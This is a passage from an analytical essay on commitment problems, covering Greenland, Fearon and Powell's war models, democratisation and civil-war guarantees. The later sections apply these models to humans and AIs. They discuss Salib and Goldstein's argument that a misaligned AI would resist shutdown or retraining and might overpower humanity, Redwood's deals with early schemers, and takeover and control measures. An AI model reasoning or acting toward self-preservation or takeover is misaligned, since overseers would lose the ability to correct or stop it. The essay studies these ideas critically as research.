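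Trump was also demanding Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and had refused to rule out taking it by force. On 17 January he threatened eight European countries that had sent soldiers there with tariffs that would last until Denmark agreed to sell. The EU considered sanctions on €93 billion of American goods, share prices fell sharply, and some Republicans in Congress objected. On 21 January Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariffs, saying he and NATO's secretary general had agreed on the framework of a deal.

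Denmark could not have held Greenland against the American army any more than Venezuela could protect its president. But Denmark had allies who could make the United States poorer, and many Americans valued the alliance. This is the kind of restraint Keohane and Ikenberry describe. It is still uncertain how much this restraint achieved, since Trump may have been bluffing to get a better deal, and the markets and Congress may have worried him more than the Europeans did.

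### How the record differs from that of constitutions

Presidents and great powers both obey rules because of what others will do if they don't. But a president who breaks the constitution can lose office while the country carries on. Yoon's opponents, for example, only had to remove him. Other states can't remove or replace the United States or China. To punish a great power, they have to give up some of their own trade or security, and they still have to deal with that power afterward.

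Great powers can also refuse a court's authority without breaking any rule. The United States did this when it withdrew its consent to be sued after Nicaragua had sued it, and again when it declined to approve new trade judges. By contrast, a president who wants to escape a constitutional court usually has to pack it, defy it openly or amend the constitution. Many have succeeded, but each step gives opponents something definite to resist.

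National leaders have also given up much more under domestic rulings than great powers have under international ones. Uribe gave up a good chance of another term as president of Colombia, and Yoon lost his office and his freedom. It is hard to find a great power that accepted a comparable loss to obey an international ruling. The American concessions to the WTO involved steel, cotton and corporate taxes, which matter to some industries but not to the country's survival or its rank. The United States and China ignored the main rulings against them on the use of force and the control of territory.

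We can't use this to calculate a compliance rate comparable to the one for term limits. Nearly every president reaches the end of a term, but great powers choose most of their treaties and can often avoid being sued, so the cases that reach a ruling are unrepresentative. Great powers may also have dropped many plans because of the likely reaction abroad, as Rawlings dropped the idea of another term in Ghana.

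Some of the clearest restraint on American conduct abroad has come from American institutions. Congress turned against the mining of Nicaragua's harbours before the International Court of Justice had ruled, and the Supreme Court ended tariffs that most American trading partners had chosen to tolerate. In both cases foreigners benefited from a dispute in which they had no vote, and they would not have benefited if Congress and the Court had agreed with the president.

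## What happens to a bargain when one side's power grows fast?

A bargain with a powerful actor lasts only while that actor has something to fear from breaking it. William III kept his bargain with Parliament because it could cut off most of his income. But power can shift, as when a country's economy outgrows its neighbours' or a rebel army disbands under a peace treaty. If both sides can see the shift coming, the bargain may collapse before the shift happens, because the side about to weaken has a reason to fight while it still can.

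### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Wars are destructive, so two governments that roughly agree on how a war would end should prefer to divide things up accordingly without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the lack of a world government doesn't explain by itself why they sometimes fail to do this, since it leaves them as free to make a deal as to fight. Sometimes they fail because each side bluffs about its strength. But they can also fail when neither is hiding anything, because one side will later have both the power and the reason to break the deal. This is called a commitment problem.

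Suppose two sides share 1 unit of income in each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Either side can start a war, which costs each of them 1 and gives the winner the entire stream. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from fighting. Its rising rival expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. War would leave them with a total of 8 instead of 10. If they instead split the income 70:30 forever, they would get 7 and 3, which is better for both.

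Now suppose that from the next period on, the declining side's chance of winning will be only 0.2. The rising side could then get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 3 for the declining side. Even if the rising side hands over the whole unit today, the declining side gets at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 by waiting. Fighting now is worth 6, so it fights. The rising side would promise the 70:30 split to avoid a fight, but both sides know it would break that promise one period later.

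If the declining side's chance falls only to 0.65, the rising side can later secure just 2.5. Waiting can then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.75 to the declining side, so a peaceful bargain exists. The table adds two cases in between.

| Declining side's chance of winning from next period | What the rising side can then secure | Most that waiting can be worth to the declining side | Is a peaceful bargain possible? |
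|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.5 | 7.75 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.4 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.5 | No |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3.7 | No |

The dividing line is at about 0.46, but the two sides may fail to reach a bargain even above it. The third column assumes that the rising side will later take only what it could get by fighting and leave the rest to its rival. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side takes everything it can without provoking a war. If the declining side's chance falls to 0.65, it will get only 5.5 from the next period on. Waiting is then worth 5.95, so the declining side narrowly prefers to fight.

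### Fear of a bad peace

Fearon thinks a declining country usually attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. People often say it attacks because it expects the rival to attack later, but he thinks this is usually wrong, since war would still hurt the stronger rival. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the world's oil could have demanded a great deal from countries that needed it.

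Some German leaders thought along these lines in 1914. Russia's army was growing quickly, and they expected a stronger Russia to press its interests in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the First World War by itself. The German government seems to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia, so fear of Russia's growth probably made Germany more willing to risk a war.

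A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The islands weren't worth a war to Finland, but giving them up would have made it easier for the Soviet Union to demand more. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Repeated dealings don't help in the most dangerous version of the problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A cheated player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can retaliate in the next round, but a gunslinger who has been shot can't, so no amount of patience makes the other's promise believable. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself, because countries have lived in peace for years with the same weapons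 they later used against each other.

### Why coups and civil wars fit the same model

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that these cases have a common cause. Preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic land can all break out because power would otherwise shift too far and too quickly. Fighting is certain to break out at some point if

δM′ − M > B − (M + N),

where B is the value of everything there is to divide, M and N are what the rising and declining sides could secure by fighting now, M′ is what the rising side could secure in the next period, and δ is the discount factor. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, they would save 2. When the declining side's chance falls to 0.2, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3, which is more than they can save. When it falls to 0.65, the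 shift is only 0.25.

This formula applies to any parties, not just states, when they can't bind themselves to a future division, each has some costly way to seize a share now, and their strength changes over time. These conditions can exist inside a country with a government and courts. Suppose a party backed by the poor governs during a recession, when the rich could easily organise a coup. The government promises to keep taxes low. But the rich know that a coup will be much harder once the economy recovers, and that the government will then want to raise taxes, so they may stage a coup during the recession.

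The model may also explain why civil wars last so long. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, while the average war between states lasted about fifteen months. After a few years of fighting, both sides know each other's strength well, so bluffing probably isn't what keeps them from settling. Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that leaders in many wars make no serious offers. We would expect this if they thought the other side would break any agreement.

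The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell describes research by Rui de Figueiredo, who found that parties that expected to lose the legislature but keep the governorship were more likely to give the governor power to veto individual spending items. De Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh also found that Democrats were more likely to impose strict procedures on state agencies when they thought their control was temporary. These parties were locking in their policies while they could, as the declining side in the example does by going to war.

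Military power rarely shifts as suddenly as power in a legislature, where a party can lose its majority overnight by losing a few seats. A side that sees itself falling behind militarily can also often spend more on weapons to make up part of the difference. Powell therefore leaves open how many wars the mechanism explains. Foreign support is a likely source of sudden change in civil wars. James Fearon and David Laitin studied 30 randomly chosen civil wars and found that they often ended after a foreign government began or stopped helping one side, usually for reasons unrelated to the fighting.

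### Promises to a crowd

*Our Argument*, a chapter of Acemoglu and Robinson's (2006) book on the origins of democracy, uses the commitment problem to explain why elites who hated democracy sometimes introduced it. The chapter distinguishes power that the law grants from de facto power, which comes from force, wealth or numbers. If two people want the same piece of fruit and there is no law, the stronger one eats it. By contrast, the Labour Party governed Britain when the chapter was written because it had won an election, even though it couldn't have beaten its opponents in a fight.

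People without the vote can still have de facto power, but usually not for long. They have to organise at a time when the government is weak and the army won't shoot. The elite may then have to offer them something, such as higher wages or cheaper bread, to prevent a revolution. But they can't count on still getting it next year, when everyone has gone home and the elite no longer has a reason to pay. They are in the same position as the declining side in the example, except that their alternative to a bargain is a revolution rather than a war.

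To make its promise believable, the elite has to give the people who want the policy the power to decide on it in future. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote does this. In 1839 the English radical J. R. Stephens called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", because working men who had the vote could secure a good dinner for years to come. In 1831 Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, presented his plan to give more people the vote, telling Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

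On this theory, people need institutions most when their power is temporary. If a crowd could threaten the government every year, it could demand what it wanted every year and wouldn't need the vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, says that bad economic institutions often persist for the same reason: the elite can't credibly promise to reform them.

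But the right to vote is also a promise that the elite could break after the crowd has gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that institutions tend to last. Many do, but this needs explaining. Part of the reason may be that voting changes who has de facto power. An elected government appoints the generals and pays the soldiers, and legal parties and unions keep their members organised between crises. Anyone who later tries to abolish elections faces people who are much better prepared to resist than the original crowd was.

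Where the vote doesn't have this effect, it may not last. After the American Civil War, the constitution guaranteed Black men the vote, and federal troops in the South helped to protect it. The last troops stopped policing Southern politics in 1877, and white Southerners then used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, although the constitutional amendment hadn't changed. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson themselves model elites who make up for lost legal power by investing in de facto power. A country may then keep its elections while its economic rules still favour the old elite.

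The theory that the threat of revolution produced democracy rests mostly on historical evidence. Unrest came before reform in Britain, Sweden, Argentina and many other countries, but it has also come before crackdowns, and some elites may have had other reasons to extend the vote. Acemoglu (2026) still teaches the theory in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, though he promises to come back to "more credible alternative theories" at the end.

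### Giving up an army for a promise

A treaty to end a civil war usually requires at least one side to give up de facto power in return for legal promises. The rebels and the government have to merge their forces into one, whereas two states that make peace both keep their armies, and if one cheats, the other is often no worse off than before. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that civil wars are so hard to settle mainly because a side that has disarmed can neither enforce the treaty nor survive an attack.

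During the talks that turned white-ruled Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than let him keep the army. He said that winning a majority while Smith controlled the soldiers was "not transference of power at all".

Disarming in stages doesn't solve the problem, because at some stage a side becomes too weak to defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack. Walter adds that groups who might be wiped out won't accept even a small risk. Such a group would reject a plan that is 95% safe, because its members would die in the other 5% of cases.

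An outside guarantor can protect both sides while they disarm. Walter thinks a guarantor is believable if it has its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show it will stay, such as stationing troops where an attacker would have to fight them. It needn't be neutral, and Britain's sympathy for white Rhodesians seems to have made them more willing to sign a settlement.

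Walter tested the theory on 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides negotiated it and it ended the war for at least five years. About 20% of the civil wars ended this way, while 55% of wars between states ended in negotiation. Serious talks took place in 17 of the civil wars.

| | Talks | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
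| Without one | 11 | 2 |

The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter says neither side in these wars had an organised army that could launch a surprise attack, so neither had to go through a dangerous period of disarmament. This fits her theory, although such an explanation is easier to find once we know how a war ended.

Her later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), covers the years up to 1992 and separates reaching an agreement from carrying it out. The two sides signed a bargain in 62% of negotiations, but they never carried out almost half of those bargains. If the quarrel itself were the main obstacle, we would expect more talks to fail before anyone signed.

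The guarantors didn't always send many troops. For Sudan's settlement in 1972, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia offered little more than a personal promise that the southern rebels would be safe. But the treaty gave the South its own government and tax revenue, and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's settlement in 1958 only shared out cabinet seats, and 14,000 American troops backed it. Walter found in the other cases too that a treaty needed less outside force when it left each side with more power.

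### Do guarantors make peace or pick easy cases?

Governments don't like to send soldiers where a war is about to resume. If they offer guarantees only when peace is likely anyway, we can learn little from the six successes about whether guarantees work.

Walter tried to rule this out in two ways. First, she looked only at the 17 wars with serious talks, which leaves out those where at least one side had no interest in settling. The link between guarantees and success remained strong. Longer and bloodier wars were more likely to reach the negotiating table, but once talks had begun, neither the war's length nor its death toll helped predict whether they would succeed. A military stalemate did help predict success, though less well than a guarantee.

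She also found in the histories that the two sides often didn't sign as soon as they had settled their political differences. Security was usually the last and hardest subject. In Uganda in 1985, the government and the rebels agreed to share power and form a joint army. They asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for peacekeepers, but Britain and Canada declined, and the two sides never carried out the agreement. In Chad in 1979, the parties had already formed a government of national unity when the promised African peacekeepers failed to arrive on time. The government collapsed within months.

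These cases show that the fighters cared about guarantees, but they don't show whether guarantees made settlements succeed or were offered where success already looked likely. Britain and Canada may have stayed away from Uganda because they could see that the agreement was going to fail. The numbers also depend on debatable choices. Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee, although three countries had promised troops. She counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although most historians date the civil war there from 1975 to 1990. If we reverse both choices, settlements succeeded in 5 of 7 cases with a guarantee and 2 of 10 without, so the gap is still large, but not every guaranteed settlement succeeded.

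It would help to know how governments decide which treaties to guarantee, but Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace* that nobody had yet studied this systematically. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna has studied the closely related question of where peacekeepers go after a ceasefire. She found that they tend to go where peace is hardest to keep, and that peace lasts longer when they are there. If guarantors also tend to choose the hardest cases, Walter's comparison may even understate how much they help.

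It is less clear how long the help lasts. The British-led troops left Zimbabwe in 1980, soon after the election that brought Mugabe to power. From 1983 his army killed thousands of civilians in the region where his former ally Joshua Nkomo had most of his support. Haile Selassie, who had guaranteed Sudan's peace, lost his throne in 1974, but the war didn't resume until 1983. That year Sudan's president ordered southern soldiers to move north and abolished the South's regional government. Southern troops mutinied, and the new war lasted until 2005. The South's own soldiers had probably done more to protect the treaty than the emperor's promise.

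### What can rescue a bargain

The declining side in the example fights because its chance of winning will drop from 0.7 to 0.2 in a single period. If the same drop takes six periods, in equal steps, peace becomes possible. The rising side can let the declining side have the whole unit of income in each of those periods and take its own larger share only afterwards. Waiting is then worth 6.28 to the declining side, which is more than it expects from fighting. With five periods, waiting is worth at most 5.87, which is not enough. If the rising side always takes as much as it can without provoking a war, the drop must take at least twelve equal steps. Governments can slow such changes with arms treaties if they can detect cheating, or the weaker side can build up its own forces.

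The rising side can also give away some of its new strength. If it gives up enough for the declining side to keep an even chance of winning, the two can reach a bargain that gives the rising side between 3.6 and 4, while an immediate war would give it only 2. It therefore has a selfish reason to make itself weaker, even without the willing followers that Ikenberry's postwar winners hoped to gain. Fearon sees this in the old European custom of compensation, by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But a government can hand over a province more easily than a growing population or a lead in technology. The other side must also be able to use what it receives without the giver's permission. The equal share of Sudan's southern command met this condition until the president began moving the soldiers.

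Outside money may be enough to prevent war in some cases. When the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.2, the rising side can offer it at most 3.7, 2.3 less than the declining side needs. A lender could supply the 2.3 today, and the rising side could repay it later and still do better than in a war. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as possible remedies. But the lender has to trust the rising side to repay once it is strong.

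A guarantor needs a good deal of force, though not the rising side's goodwill. In the same example, it would have to make the rising side lose about 2.6 by breaking the bargain, on top of the 1 it would lose in any war. The guarantor must still be able to do this after the rising side has finished growing. Britain was far stronger than either army in Rhodesia and would remain so. In 1914 no country could have promised Germany to keep Russia out of the Balkans once Russia had grown stronger.

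## Would anyone stand above both humans and AIs to enforce their agreements?

Anyone enforcing a bargain between humans and AI systems would need the power to punish both, and would have to keep that power as the AI systems grew stronger. Governments have it today because they can punish AI companies, and the companies can switch off their systems. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what could keep the peace once governments lose that power. They divide AI systems into three groups by power. Humans can reliably control the weakest, and the strongest could reliably overpower humanity. The middle group is a wide range of systems with very roughly human abilities, which might win a war against humans but would risk losing it.

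### While humans can switch AI systems off

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to keep foreign nationals from using its two latest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026), the company complied by taking both offline. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after reviewing its national security concerns. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

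Anthropic would presumably have preferred to keep selling its best products for those two and a half weeks, so the order did bind the company. The models were only the product affected, like cars in a recall. The case shows that a state can stand above an AI company, but we learn little from it about whether anyone could make a capable AI system obey an order it wanted to resist.

This authority also stops at the border. American officials can't order a Chinese company to withdraw a model, and nobody can withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded. International rules about AI depend on the same things as other treaties.

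Inside one country, the order at this stage looks constitutional to the companies and their customers, who can sue the government as the importers did over the emergency tariffs. An AI system can't sue anyone. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law treats it as property, which its owner may copy, alter or delete, and that courts and police will help the owner do so. They say the AI is in what Hobbes called a state of nature, because the law gives it no protection.

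This causes little trouble while AI systems are weak. On their account, it becomes dangerous when a system is capable, plans ahead and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The first system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the government will take the company's side, so the system has a reason to disable the government too. Threatening it with penalties for bad behaviour won't deter it much, since it already expects the company to shut it down.

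### A promise that no court could enforce

Salib and Goldstein model a case where the two sides are closer to equal, with humans as one player and AIs as the other. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
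|---|---|---|
| AIs leave humans alone | 3,000 each | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| AIs attack | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

These are the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0) multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack. Repeating the game can't help, because an attacker has to make sure the other side never recovers, which leaves the loser unable to retaliate in the next round. Salib and Goldstein say that the real situation might be a less dangerous game, and that they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

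Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it. If the AIs broke it by overpowering humanity, no working court would be left, and if humans broke it by deleting the AIs, no AIs would be left to bring a case. Hobbes left the sovereign out of the social covenant for a similar reason.

Humans could instead give AIs a legal right not to be deleted, while still making them work mostly for human goals. In the article's example, this raises what an obedient AI gets from 0 to 1,500 and leaves its human owners with 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so the result is peace. It is a strange peace because it would collapse if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, since the AI would then do best to attack them.

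Such a right is also fragile. Humans have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of the prize they would win by an unopposed attack and still keep more than 3,000, so the prize must be above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that with a prize of 3,999 no such right can keep the peace. Humans would also be tempted to take the right back, because everything it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share. They would be even more tempted if they expected the AIs to grow stronger, like the declining side in the shifting-power model.

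### Peace through small contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose a different set of rights. The law would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as corporations already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals.

Without a court, each such trade is a small prisoner's dilemma, because whoever delivers second can take the goods and give nothing back. In the model, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both keep the contract. If either side breaks it, a court makes the cheat pay damages, and each ends up with 2 after legal costs, so both keep the contract. The court can still enforce the contract after a breach, such as a failure to deliver a vaccine, because the breach doesn't destroy the court.

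In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview with Filan, Salib imagines humans and AIs choosing each day between a war and another small contract. They can have the war only once, and an unopposed attack brings in 5,000. Trade brings in only 3 a round, but after 1,667 rounds, or about four and a half years at one contract a day, it has brought in 5,001. If both sides expect to trade for longer than that, each does better by leaving the other alone.

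The article cites some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. These results make the idea more believable, but all the traders were humans, and none of them could expect to gain permanent control of the world by attacking.

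An order of this kind would resemble a constitution in everyday matters. Courts could settle disputes between humans and AIs, and could fine an AI or ban it from a line of business. But nobody would stand above the two sides to stop either from destroying the courts. In that respect, humans and AIs would be like two great powers that trade and keep the peace because war would leave them worse off.

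Enforcement depends largely on whether the AIs act together. Salib and Goldstein think they might, since copies of one system could share goals and coordinate easily. If the AIs had different goals, some might help humans punish a rule-breaker. The order would then be closer to a constitutional state, where a ruler's former supporters can help remove him.

### Does trade pay enough?

Salib and Goldstein say that only the ranking of the payoffs in their first table matters, not their exact values. This is true of a single game, but once the game repeats, the result depends on how a gain of 3 a round compares with a prize of 5,000.

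It also depends on the discount factor, δ. The article leaves out discounting and says in a footnote that including it would generally mean only that cooperation takes more rounds to win. That is true only if the players are very patient. Endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so at a lower δ no number of rounds is enough.

| Discount factor per round | Over a year of daily rounds | Value of endless trade | Rounds before trade is worth more than attacking |
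|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 0.96 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 0.83 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 0.80 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 3,000 | Never |

A threshold of 0.9994 per contract is only about 0.80 a year if contracts are daily. If they are monthly, it is about 0.993 a year, which few people or governments could meet. In general, if the two sides discount the future by 5% a year, trade has to bring each of them at least 5% of the prize every year. So the model gives a reason for peace if trade between humans and AIs is very valuable compared with what an attacker could seize, but it doesn't show that trade would be that valuable.

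The article oddly assumes that a player who attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. This makes peace easier to sustain, because after 1,667 rounds an attack would leave the attacker poorer and the peace would be safe. But humans wouldn't lose the vaccines they already have when a war starts. If both sides keep what they have earned, an attack is as tempting on the ten-thousandth day as on the first, and on each day the trade still to come has to be worth 5,000 to deter it.

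The appendix depends on the same assumption. Its game has only three rounds, in which trade earns 4 a round and an unopposed attack earns 10. Three rounds of trade earn 12, so the players cooperate. But if they could keep their earnings, a player who traded twice and then attacked would have 18, and the peace would break down in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. Elsewhere, Salib and Goldstein say that the peace needs a game with no fixed number of rounds.

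### How much trust peace would need

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the final game a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

We can work out how much trust this requires. Suppose one side thinks the other will trade with probability q and will otherwise attack, and that lasting trade is worth V. Trading brings it qV on average, while attacking brings 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is the better choice only if

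q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If trade is worth 5,001, the total after 1,667 rounds, it only just beats an attack, and a side has to be more than 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If trade is worth 6,000, a 50% chance that the other won't attack is enough, and if it is worth 30,000, a 4% chance is enough. Very profitable trade therefore makes peace possible between parties who hardly trust each other.

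In the laboratory games that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected, many experienced players cheated although even odds were enough to make cooperation worthwhile. This suggests some caution here. Those players could lose a little money and try again with someone else.

Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to build trust. Humans could force a weak AI to work entirely for them, so paying it instead would mean giving something up, which is more convincing than a speech. But humans might then be unable to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if some AIs did something terrifying, people would unite against them, and the rights would probably not prevent this. This may well be true, but an AI that reached the same conclusion would have less reason to rely on the rights, particularly if humans might blame it for what other AIs had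 done.

### What the fixed payoffs leave out

In the model, the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 forever and is the same for both sides. In practice, AI systems are improving quickly. If everyone knew when AIs would become strong enough to take everything, humans would want to attack just before then, and the peace would unravel in the same way.

An uncertain date is less destructive. Suppose humans would get nothing once AIs became dominant, and that this could happen on any day. With daily contracts worth 3, humans would do better by attacking immediately if they put the chance above about 20% a year, even if they valued future gains as much as present ones. At 5% a year, they would do better by trading.

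Salib and Goldstein see part of this problem, accepting that an AI could use its contract rights to grow rich, buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed peace. They argue that the rights still lower the risk on balance, because war is almost certain without them and at worst the rights would delay it. But a later war could be much worse for humans, who might have had some chance of winning an early one.

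They therefore don't want AIs to have a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their affairs private. Regulators could require an AI to record how it uses computing power and to hand over copies of itself for inspection. The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how far the violation had helped the AI towards power, since it might not have harmed anyone yet. Fines can deter an AI that has property to lose, but not one awaiting deletion.

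Humans could also give AIs more to lose from attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency shutdown system, which would be useful even if it only sometimes worked, or a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. Losing that production would hurt the AIs more than the humans, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. A judge could fine an AI for hiding a stock of chips, but rival states also use arms limits, inspections and threats of destruction to restrain each other. Such limits, like those in the naval treaty of 1922, would achieve little if one side cheated and the other failed to notice or was afraid to respond.

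### Why would an AI believe a human promise?

An AI that keeps its side of a bargain also needs humans to keep theirs. Salib and Goldstein think an AI could hold property safely without the vote, because governments rarely tax foreign companies out of existence when they benefit from trading with them. But they note in a footnote that Portugal's Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and used the money to hunt for more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade there, and the country lost much of its commercial class. The king and the nobles could do little about it. Even when a government benefits from trade, some of its officials may gain from robbing the traders.

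The problem is especially hard for early AI systems, which have no legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over but could help humans stop more dangerous ones later. Humans have to offer more to an AI that doubts they will pay. If it puts the chance of payment at one in four, it will want four times as much.

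An AI has good reason to doubt that humans will keep a deal. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses why developers may want to show an AI false information, and an AI that knows this may mistake a genuine offer for a test. The AI would also usually work first, and humans would fulfill their side years later, when they might have better systems and no longer need its help. This is a commitment problem in which humans are the side that may later break the deal.

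In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) offers a way around the AI's lack of legal rights, an idea that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The AI names several people it trusts, and the company signs a separate contract with each. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company. In return, the company agrees to pay that person if the AI behaves as promised and would spend the money acceptably. The person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. If the company doesn't pay, the person can sue, and promises to spend any settlement the same way.

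The AI can't enforce the promise made to it, so it has to trust the people it chose and trust courts to enforce those people's contracts, as courts do every day. But it no longer has to trust the company or hope that judges will side with a machine against humans. It could also choose people in several countries, in case one country's courts failed.

This replaces one unenforceable promise with another, though probably a better one. Nardo expects most of the credibility to come from particular people's habit of keeping their word. Hobbes thought this too rare to rely on, but the scheme needs only a few such people, and the AI picks them. A commenter on the proposal suggests holding the money in escrow so that the chosen people aren't tempted to keep it. Redwood Research had already suggested a foundation whose trustees would represent the AIs' interests.

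None of these arrangements helps if the AI can't tell whether the contract exists. A company that controls everything its AI reads could invent the contract, the lawyers and an email from a trusted researcher. Nardo admits to having no clever solution. An AI with free access to the internet would be harder to fool, since a video call is harder to fake than an email, but it would also be harder for humans to monitor.

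A company that wants to make many deals has a reason to honour the early ones. Later AIs might learn from their training data how it treated earlier models and refuse to deal with it if it had cheated, as merchants might refuse to lend to a king who had defaulted. Nardo would be happy to start with as little as a $100 donation to charity at an AI's request. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out a policy that companies could adopt so that a model could recognise and believe an honest offer.

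Some readers think the whole proposal is a mistake. Stephen Fowler objects that it would leave prominent researchers feeling obliged to a non-human party and give a manipulative AI another way to influence society. Others point out that a sufficiently advanced AI would gain far more by breaking any deal than by keeping it. Nardo replies that the scheme is only for AIs that can't yet take over. For such AIs, the scheme resembles a constitutional order more than relations between states, because it ties the AI's claim to people whom the legal system already protects.

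### When AI systems have nothing to fear

Under AI dominance, AI systems could reliably defeat any human attempt to stop or punish them. The people chosen could still win their case against the company, but no court could make the AIs do anything. Salib and Goldstein write that "[w]e are dead either way", whether or not we grant AIs rights, if the first AIs considered for rights are already this powerful and have no use for humans.

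Their account of how peace fails has two parts, and dominance removes only one of them for certain. The first is the cost of war. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 40%. Both can do better by keeping the peace and dividing the 20% that a war would destroy. If the AIs were sure to win, a war would give them 80%, so humans could keep at most 20% in a peaceful bargain. If the AIs could also win without destroying anything they wanted, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

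The second part is the benefit of trade, which might last longer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant for $300 because the half-hour would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can make trade worthwhile even for someone who is better at everything. An AI that was mainly short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to look after its servers and use its chips for something it valued more.

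This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". An AI with no shortages would have no reason to hire anyone. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, so they expect trade to remain worthwhile long after AIs surpass humans at most tasks.

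They may be right about this and still overestimate how well it would protect people. In their final table, the AIs can only trade with humans or destroy them. But their earlier example includes a third choice, in which humans make AIs work for them and give the AIs just enough to prevent a revolt. A dominant AI could do the same to humans. If it needed people to maintain its servers, it would have a reason to keep some of them alive and healthy, but not to pay them fairly or respect their property.

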